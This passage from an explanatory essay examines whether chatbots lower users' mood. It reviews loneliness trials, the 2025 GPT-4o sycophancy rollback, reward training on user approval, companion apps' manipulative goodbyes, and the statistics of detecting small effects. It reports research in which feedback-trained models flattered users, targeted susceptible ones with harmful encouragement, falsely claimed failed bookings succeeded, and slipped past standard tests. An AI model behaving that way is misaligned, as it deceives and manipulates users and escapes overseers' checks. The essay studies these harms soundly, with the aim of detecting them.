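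In both trials, a month of personal conversations had little detectable effect on how people felt in general, but it made them more willing to turn to AI.

### Adding conversations and taking AI away

Trials from 2026 provide the missing comparison. The largest, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, asked some of its French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants, about half in each group.

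The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and their depressive affect rose. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. This is the most direct evidence so far that daily conversations with a chatbot can make people feel worse over several weeks, even though nobody had designed the chatbots to do so.

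The effect may still be small, because with about 6,000 people in each group, even a difference of 0.04 SD would be statistically significant. Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person "slightly less inclined" to go out or call somebody. That would fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that people who discussed their own lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

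If rumination is the cause, the AI may matter less than the daily task of dwelling on personal matters, which the control group did not have. A better comparison would give the control group a similar task. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) did this on a smaller scale, with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a supportive chatbot, another texted another student, and a third wrote a brief journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

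The French trial also assigned conversations to people who might never have sought them. In two laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. Only among participants who had preferred the AI did those who got it rate the conversation clearly better than those who got a human. People who already choose to confide in a chatbot may therefore get more out of it than the average participant in the French trial did.

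Taking AI away from existing users avoids that problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day, so both groups gave something up, as in the Facebook experiment. The researchers blocked more than 30 AI services to enforce the break.

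Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD (p = 0.03). Participants also met more people in person, felt better supported, and did not work less. The study found no significant effect on their emotional state. But if that measure was about as precise as the one for loneliness, the trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 SD found for Facebook.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, so the benefit probably had little to do with the tone of their conversations. Some participants described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. This matters for detection because an assistant could make people lonelier just by saving them the trouble of asking someone else, even if none of its messages were gloomy, flattering or clingy.

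Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. Unlike the lift from a friendly conversation, this effect had not faded, perhaps because it came from renewed contact with other people. The break may also not have fully ended, since the group still reported using AI less than the comparison group. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, so the result is somewhat uncertain.

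People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but how many minutes a day they normally spent with AI made no difference. One would expect this pattern if the social harm of using AI built up slowly over months or years. But the researchers could not randomly assign account age, and people who signed up early probably differ from later users in other ways.

Observational studies have the same difficulty. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not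 significantly predict a loss of connection. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But people who are already losing touch with others may be the most likely to keep using an AI companion.

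## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and other effects of training for approval

In the trials described so far, researchers decided how each chatbot would treat people. Companies that sell chatbots leave part of that decision to training, which can reward replies that users like. The best-documented case of this having unintended effects is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

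### What changed, and why the tests looked good

Most of the public information comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update was supposed to improve the default personality of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

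OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Even a modest extra signal can change which replies score highest. In an invented example, the existing signals give a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.7. Training then favours the flattering reply once the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the total weight. OpenAI describes something similar. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the thumbs signal and better use of memory, together weakened the primary signal, which had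 been limiting sycophancy.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to chat with the model, and runs an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people on the old one. For the April 2025 update, the automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experienced staff said that it felt slightly off. The release process had no test that tracked sycophancy and did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

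An A/B test is a randomised experiment, so the problem was what OpenAI measured. An update trained partly on thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whatever its other effects on people.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that ChatGPT agreed with them even when a prompt called for some pushback, as MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes. One person complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. The software developer Simon Willison called the episode a "big story" and noted that several journalists had already contacted him about it (Willison, 2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took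 about a day.

### Would anyone have noticed a slower change?

Users could compare ChatGPT's behaviour at the weekend with its behaviour a few days earlier. They could also compare their experiences with each other, because everyone had received the same update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints.

People also notice sudden changes in the other direction. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions responded to a personality update with grief. In 2023, the companion app Replika made its chatbots less romantic, and some users who had become attached to them had mental health crises, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*.

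A steady level of flattery is much easier to overlook than a sudden increase, because users could easily assume that this is just how assistants talk. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Later in 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

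If OpenAI had introduced the same change in twelve monthly steps, each step would probably have done slightly better than the last in its A/B test, and complaints would not have surged in a single weekend. The company could still have discovered the drift by comparing the newest version with one from a year before. But that check could fail if the change differed between users, so that the assistant flattered one person, discouraged another and treated most people as before. Users would also have no common version to compare.

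This slower update is hypothetical. One case can't show how often companies make such changes without anyone noticing, because a change becomes public only if somebody notices it.

Noticing sycophancy doesn't protect everyone from it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who responded by limiting the chatbot to practical tasks, but one user wrote that, out of loneliness, "you begin accepting it".

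### What sycophancy might do to mood

OpenAI wrote that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, but its posts contain no measurements of anyone's mood. The company's description suggests that the effect would vary between people, because a model that validates doubts and reinforces negative emotions would strengthen whatever mood the user was already in. As with Facebook, an average could hide these opposite effects, even across millions of users.

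At the extreme, *Position* (2026) cites reports of delusional spirals. Users said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. These are individual reports, so they can't show how common such cases are or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

There is experimental evidence of a more everyday harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, brief interactions with sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. If a model told the woman in the earlier example that she had done nothing wrong in the quarrel with her sister, she might feel better that evening and decide not to call her. The comfort would probably fade within a day or two, but a rift could affect her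 mood for months. The carry-over arithmetic may therefore underestimate influences that change what people do. The lasting drop in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks may be another sign of this.

### Training on heart emojis

Meta has described its use of approval signals in more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies as a sign of approval. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They trained a program to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward signal alongside signals for helpfulness and safety.

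In a test with real users, a version that gave the heart signal a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. If the baseline rate was 0.1%, the larger increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. People often use hearts to end a conversation warmly. Under strong training, the model learned to exploit this by repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Han and colleagues thought the smaller weight struck a healthy balance.

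The experiment gives direct evidence that training on real users' approval can change a chatbot's emotional tone, and that very few reactions are enough. The chatbot became more cheerful, but the researchers did not measure how this made people feel. A warmer tone may also come with more errors and more sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised models' error rate by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when users had stated a belief. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector made their chatbot both friendlier and more sycophantic.

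Training a model to get users to return would probably be harder than training it to get heart reactions. Han and colleagues mention a user's return the next day as one signal developers could train on, but caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies.

### Models that misbehaved only with some users

Everyone received the same GPT-4o update, but training for approval can also produce a model that treats some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before the ChatGPT incident. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the first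 model to make the approved kinds of reply more likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to return to drugs or violence. In a more realistic set-up, only some users rewarded such replies. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It also learned to do this when the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

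Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Williams and colleagues also had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in one setting it made the problem harder to see. The chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users gave it bad ratings if it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with the filter it stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such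 weather. The gloomy assistant in the earlier example could easily make a remark like this. Nobody had told the chatbot to discourage users, and it learned to do so only because they gave better ratings when they were talked out of a trip than when they were told the booking had failed.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. An investigator would therefore usually find no admission of bad intent in such reasoning.

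All the users in the study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The training also rewarded success within one or two turns. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The study therefore shows how targeting can arise, but not how a model could learn to shift someone's mood over months.

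Later work clarified when targeting occurs. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns if it can't see which users want validation. They trained a model to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong from none to half across runs. They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault.

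For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training population, the model sided with at-fault posters 3 to 4 points more often. Before training, it sided with about 34% of them, and training without any validation-seekers left that share almost unchanged. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from others as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking to be told when they were wrong helped posters only slightly. In the runs where a quarter or half of the users sought validation, support for at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked for this and by 13 points when they made no request. Again, standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change.

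When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, its behaviour mostly matched what Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed users who wanted validation almost every time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others.

The GPT-4o update looked more like the general shift than like targeting, and the public could see it. An assistant that remembers its users may be closer to meeting the conditions for targeting. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a user's opening message predicted their goal with 63% accuracy, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Months of conversations would presumably reveal far more about who responds to comfort or praise. It is unclear how explicit the information has to be, because a meaningless label for each type of user did not lead to targeting in the one run that tested this.

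### Manipulative goodbyes

Some emotional tactics are much easier to find. AI companion apps let people chat with an invented friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user wants to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, 1,200 in total, the researchers said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the chatbot's reply.

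In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental wellness and produced no such replies, so companion chatbots can avoid these tactics.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

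| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, although the averages in the table give nearly 16 times for messages and 6 times for time spent. These multiples are large mainly because people who received a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds.

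The extra engagement after manipulative replies came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count a second goodbye or a complaint, and a model trained on that count would learn to provoke more of both.

It is unclear whether the companies intended any of this. The Harvard Gazette interview *Got emotional wellness app it may be doing more harm than good* (2025) suggests that they may not know about the specific tactics. But they often optimise their apps for engagement, so they know in general terms that their models learn to keep people using the apps.

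Two people who read the replies one at a time agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative. They would find no comparable replies to mark in the gloomy assistant's 180 conversations. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who co-wrote a 2026 catalogue of 37 manipulative design patterns in chatbots, told 404 Media that most are "small and incremental" in each interaction but add up. It is plausible that their effects accumulate, but a catalogue can show only that the patterns exist.

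The "one more thing" reply is harder to classify than the others because a friend might say the same, so an investigator would need to count how often it follows a goodbye. It was the most effective tactic, and it did not make people more inclined to quit. Participants who read the exchange rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting it.

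A company that pays attention to complaints and cancellations therefore has much more reason to remove the guilt and the arm-grabbing than to remove the hint. Similarly, the filter in the booking experiment removed the lie about the ticket but left the doubts about the weather.

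## A worked example: how many people it takes to detect a small mood shift

An assistant could lower its users' mood without doing anything they would complain about, but measuring their mood might reveal the shift. How hard the shift is to detect depends mainly on its size. Suppose the gloomy assistant lowers its users' average mood by between 0.01 and 0.10 SD, or 0.2 to 2 points on the 100-point mood slider described earlier.

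### One user with a diary

The woman in the earlier example could rate her mood every evening for a while before and after she starts using the assistant, then compare the two averages. Suppose the assistant lowers her mood by 2 points, her daily ratings have an SD of 15 points, and the correlation between one day's rating and the next is 0.3.

If the days were independent, the difference between an average of n days before and n days after would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of 15 × √(2/n). A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time by chance. Researchers also want a high probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, which is called statistical power. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in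 total. Solving 2 = 2.80 × 15 × √(2/n) gives about 880 days in each period.

Her daily ratings are not independent, though. A bad Tuesday after a bad Monday may be partly the same bad mood, so it adds less information than a separate bad day would. The usual correction is to multiply the number of days by (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 1.86. She therefore needs about 1,640 days of ratings before she starts using the assistant and as many after, nine years in total. Detecting a shift of 1 point would take 36 years.

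These assumptions are close to what diary studies find. In the Bronx study by Lücke and colleagues, a typical person's ratings varied around their own average with an SD of 13 points for negative feelings and 15 for positive ones. *Integrating active and passive digital phenotyping to study the temporal dynamics* (Stromberg, Bohnert and colleagues, 2025) found a day-to-day correlation of 0.33 in daily mood ratings collected for up to a year from 252 adults with bipolar disorder. Other estimates range from the overnight figure of 0.19 in the Bronx study to 0.45 for negative emotions in *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV*. With an SD of 15, correlations in that range mean that each half of the diary would need between 1,300 and 2,330 days. Stromberg and colleagues' participants rated their mood on 129 days on average, and none on more than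 348.

Even a nine-year diary would prove little, because her life would change during it. In the Bronx, people's baselines differed between study periods nine months apart, with an SD of about 4 points, so a 2-point difference between two long stretches of someone's life is unremarkable. She could deal with this by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to use the assistant that day. But she would still need nearly five years, and she would be comparing the assistant with no assistant, rather than a gloomy assistant with a neutral one.

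Clinical researchers monitor individuals' moods for warning signs of depression, but they look for much larger changes. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) tests a method borrowed from factory quality control. The method compares each new rating with the person's baseline and keeps a running average in which the latest rating has a weight of 10%. An alarm goes off when this average passes a limit, here about 0.55 of the person's SD. With that limit, a person whose mood hasn't changed gets a false alarm after about 370 ratings on average.

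The smallest shift they tested was 0.25 SD. The woman's 2-point shift is 0.13 of her own SD. That would move the running average only a quarter of the way to the limit, so only a run of bad days would set off the alarm. Schreuder and colleagues cite studies in which negative feelings were about 0.4 SD lower on weekends, which is a bigger difference than the woman's shift.

### Two randomised groups

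Researchers can do much better with many people and random assignment. They could give one group the gloomy assistant and another a neutral one, then ask everyone to rate their mood once at the end. News, seasons and family quarrels would affect both groups about equally. If d is the shift in SD, the same reasoning as for the diary gives

people per group = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The last column of this table assumes that the researchers also measured mood at the start:

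| Shift | Points on the slider | People per group | With a baseline correlated 0.8 with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 2 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 SD | 1 | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.034 SD | 0.7 | 13,580 | 4,890 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.4 | 39,250 | 14,130 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.2 | 157,000 | 56,520 |

The third row shows the size of the effect that eight weeks of covert argument had on opinions in a trial with roughly 1,050 people per group.

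A baseline measure helps because much of the variation in mood comes from lasting differences between people. If the baseline correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, it explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the outcome. The remaining 36% is noise, so the researchers need only 36% as many people as they would without it.

A single rating is too weak a baseline for this. In the Bronx study, about half of the variation in ratings was between people, so two ratings from the same person on different days would have a correlation of only about 0.5. That would reduce the required sample by a quarter rather than two-thirds. Averaging four ratings before and four after, spaced well apart, would raise the correlation to 0.8 if people's baselines didn't change. A longer questionnaire may need fewer repeats. In *Capturing daily well-being*, differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation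 in daily scores.

The Facebook and Instagram experiments by Allcott and colleagues had 17,802 and 13,480 respondents in their final surveys. Only 27% of participants were in the six-week group, because paying them cost six times as much. An uneven split reduces power, so the experiments were about as informative as ones with two equal groups of 7,000 people each for Facebook and 5,300 each for Instagram. By the formula, they could reliably detect effects of about 0.047 and 0.054 SD. These figures are approximate because they ignore the experiments' baseline measures and survey weights. They fit the results, though, since the Facebook estimate of 0.060 SD was clearly significant and the Instagram estimate of 0.041 SD was borderline.

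### If the assistant affects only a few people

The formula uses the average shift, which can be tiny even if some people are badly affected. Suppose the assistant lowers the mood of 2% of its users by 0.5 SD, or 10 points, and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.01 SD, and detecting that takes 157,000 people per group.

Counting the people with very low mood may work better. The cut-off could be the score below which 10% of the neutral assistant's users fall. If the affected 2% would otherwise have scored less than 10 points above this cut-off, they all fall below it, and the share of people there rises from 10% to 12%. Detecting that rise takes about 3,840 people per group. Comparing averages is much weaker because it includes the ups and downs of the unaffected 98%, while the count ignores any change that doesn't cross the cut-off.

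The advantage depends on where the affected people start. If they are spread evenly across the population, few of them are close enough to cross the cut-off. The share below it rises only to 10.2%, and the researchers would need about 260,000 people per group, more than they would need to compare averages. Counting people below the cut-off works better than comparing averages once more than about 15% of the affected people cross it. That is plausible if the people most easily influenced are already in a low mood, but nobody has shown this for chatbots.

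Researchers can also study only the people they expect to be vulnerable, such as those who score high on a questionnaire about repetitive worrying. If this group is a tenth of all users and contains everyone who is affected, its average mood falls by 0.10 SD, and 1,570 people from the group in each arm are enough. If it contains only half of those affected, the number rises to 6,280, which is still far below 157,000.

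Researchers have to choose the group before they see the results. Someone who tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" when there is none. Allcott and colleagues found a large benefit for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but they had not planned that analysis, so a new study is needed to confirm the result.

Opposite effects that cancel out in the average are even harder to detect. Suppose mood rises by 0.1 SD in half of the users and falls by the same amount in the other half, regardless of how they felt before. The only trace is a slightly wider spread of scores, and detecting it would take more than 300,000 people per group.

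Statisticians have developed tests for the effects on individuals. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) points out that an average can't show whether a treatment helped a few people or nearly everyone. We can't observe the effect on any one person, because nobody can use both versions of the assistant over the same months. But random assignment alone lets researchers put limits on how large the effects were among the most affected people. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) adds that a standard test based on ranking everyone's scores is usually poor at this, because its result depends mainly on the average. Even the better tests would probably have trouble detecting the 2% in this example, because many unaffected people have the same score as someone whose mood has fallen by 10 points.

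### Is a shift of 0.05 SD worth finding?

If moods follow a normal distribution, the cut-off for the lowest 10% is 1.28 SD below the average. When everyone's mood falls by 0.05 SD, the same cut-off is 1.23 SD below the new average, and 10.9% of people are under it. Among 100 million users, that is 900,000 more people. The proportional increase is larger for rarer low moods, with the share below the cut-off for the lowest 1% rising to about 1.14%, an increase of a seventh.

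These 900,000 people have not necessarily become ill, since they were all already within a point of the cut-off. The number also rests on the assumption that everyone's mood falls by the same amount.

*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the same question about the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues found that mood was 0.16 SD better among participants who earned $50,000 to $100,000 than among those who earned less, and 0.09 SD better among college graduates than among non-graduates. The improvement from leaving Facebook was therefore more than a third of the mood gap between the income groups. That is not trivial, though few people would notice it in themselves.

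Very large studies can make trivial effects statistically significant, which is a common objection to them. With a million people per group, a shift of 0.004 SD, or 0.08 points on the slider, would count as a detection. But significance only means that an effect is probably not zero. Researchers can decide beforehand what size of shift would matter, then report the range of effects that fits the data. If the whole range lies between 0.001 and 0.007 SD, the effect is real and almost certainly too small to worry about. A company that wanted to show that its assistant does not depress people would need an equally large sample, because a small study that finds no effect can't rule out one of 0.05 SD.

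A tiny effect could still matter as evidence of attempted manipulation. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to discourage people would have tried to manipulate them even if the attempt moved their mood by only 0.004 SD.

### Holdout groups and staggered releases

A company can make the randomised comparison with its own users by keeping a holdout group, a random set of people who stay on an unchanged version. This is especially useful for detecting slow drift that separate tests of each update can miss. If twelve updates each lowered mood by 0.01 SD, detecting the effect of any one of them would take mood ratings from 157,000 people per group, while detecting the combined 0.12 SD drop would take about 1,090 per group.

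Ordinary product tests are too short for this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Companies then extrapolate, which usually works for the outcomes they care about. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

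The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these people were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more than the holdout group after three months. Changing a chatbot's tone may be more like these cases than like changing the colour of a button. But all of these experiments measured activity, and none shows how mood develops over time.

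Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, although few companies run many because of the cost. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes one with about 666,000 people in each group on the Chinese app WeChat. If the company had known everyone's mood, it could have detected a shift as small as 0.005 SD. But people have to report their mood, whereas apps record clicks automatically. If 1% of the participants had answered a survey, each group would have had 6,660 people, and the smallest detectable shift would have been about 0.05 SD. That response rate is realistic, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the Facebook experiment.

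Results from holdout groups can also be hard to interpret. After a year, an old version of an assistant gives worse answers and has a different tone, and either could affect people's mood. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments test a series of changes, because companies keep updating one of the versions. To isolate tone, a company would have to give both groups the same up-to-date model and vary only its tone. A holdout group also can't reveal a harm that was already present in the old version. According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing features in stages, most holdouts run for a long time and end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them mainly when people's response is likely to change over time, which is the concern with slow manipulation.

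A cheaper option is a staggered release, in which the company gives the update to randomly chosen groups on different dates and compares those who have it with those still waiting. Everyone eventually gets the new version, so the comparison lasts only as long as the wait. If moods fade as quickly as diary studies suggest, a four-week wait is long enough, because the shift levels off within days. If 99% of each day's shift carried over to the next day, only about a quarter of the eventual effect would be visible after 30 days, and the company would need about 15 times as many people to detect it.

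Outsiders can sometimes use a staggered release that nobody randomised. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and Allcott and colleagues cite a study that used these dates. When Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. This method assumes that mental health at the two sets of colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way. A chatbot that launches in some countries before others would allow a similar comparison, but countries differ more than colleges do.

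### Surveys without a control group

A national survey that tracks mood as more people start using an assistant would need a very large sample. If a fifth of adults use the assistant and it lowers their mood by 0.05 SD, the national average falls by 0.01 SD, and each round of the survey needs 157,000 people to detect this.

The larger problem is that mood also changes for other reasons. The 2020 election alone seems to have moved the mood of the Facebook experiment's comparison group by more than 0.05 SD. Allcott and colleagues also report that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, or about 0.026 SD a year. A survey could not separate a new assistant's effect from a trend of that size. Interview timing can also shift the results. If negative feelings are 0.4 SD lower at weekends, increasing the share of interviews held at weekends by 5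 percentage points from one year to the next would produce an apparent improvement of 0.02 SD.

Following the same people before and after they start using an assistant introduces another bias. In *Screening accuracy of a 14-day smartphone ambulatory assessment of depression symptoms*, mood ratings fell by about 0.2 SD over two weeks in which participants only rated their mood and symptoms on an app. Daily scores in *Capturing daily well-being* also declined slightly. People may tire of the questions or become more honest in their answers. A fall of 0.2 SD is four times the 0.05 SD shift in this example, and without a control group it would look like an effect of the assistant.

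Comparing users with non-users removes shared trends but not differences between the two groups, such as how lonely they already were. Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably fix this. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, in which researchers tried to recover the experimental results from observational data. Even methods with detailed controls often gave biased answers, some with the wrong sign. Surveys are still useful for spotting large changes and deciding where to run an experiment.

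### Drop-out and false alarms

Random assignment keeps the two groups comparable only if people in both keep answering. Suppose an extra 2% of the gloomy assistant's users stop responding, and they are the users with the lowest mood. The average of those who remain is then 0.05 SD higher than it should be, enough to hide a real fall of that size. If the people who leave are only 1 SD below average, the bias is 0.02 SD. A larger sample does not reduce the bias in either case.

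Allcott and colleagues' study had a gap of this kind. About 10% of the Facebook participants and 13% of the Instagram participants did not complete the final survey, and those who stayed off the platform were about two percentage points more likely to finish it. When the researchers recalculated the results under the most extreme assumptions about who the extra respondents were, the improvement in the mood index from leaving Facebook remained above zero, but the improvement from leaving Instagram did not. A study of an assistant would also have to survey people who had stopped using it, because people it had made miserable might be the first to quit.

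Companies that watch an experiment continuously face the opposite problem of seeing effects that don't exist. The 5% risk of a false alarm is for a single test at a planned time. If someone tests the growing data ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, the risk is about 19%. If they keep checking indefinitely, it approaches 100%, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) explains.

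*Always Valid Inference* (2015) set out a solution for online experiments. Its tests require stronger evidence, so that the total risk of a false positive stays below 5% however often anyone checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked a method of this kind on simulated surveys with no real effects, testing after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional tests produced far too many false positives, while the new tests kept the rate below 5%. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe the method's commercial use on an Adobe platform in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*. These tests usually need more people to detect a given effect than a single planned test does.

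These methods control the risk within one experiment, but a large platform runs thousands. If a company measured mood in 10,000 harmless experiments a year, about 500 would show a significant change at the 5% level, half of them for the worse. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 10, but each experiment would then need about 2.2 times as many people.

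## What companies can see in their conversation logs

To learn users' moods directly, a company has to ask, and few users answer. But it already stores what they write to its chatbot, and a language model can cheaply label millions of those conversations for signs such as distress or dependence. A model used this way is called a log classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from log classifiers. These analyses are the closest thing so far to monitoring the emotional side of ordinary chatbot use, though none set out to measure mood.

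### Labelling conversations that nobody reads

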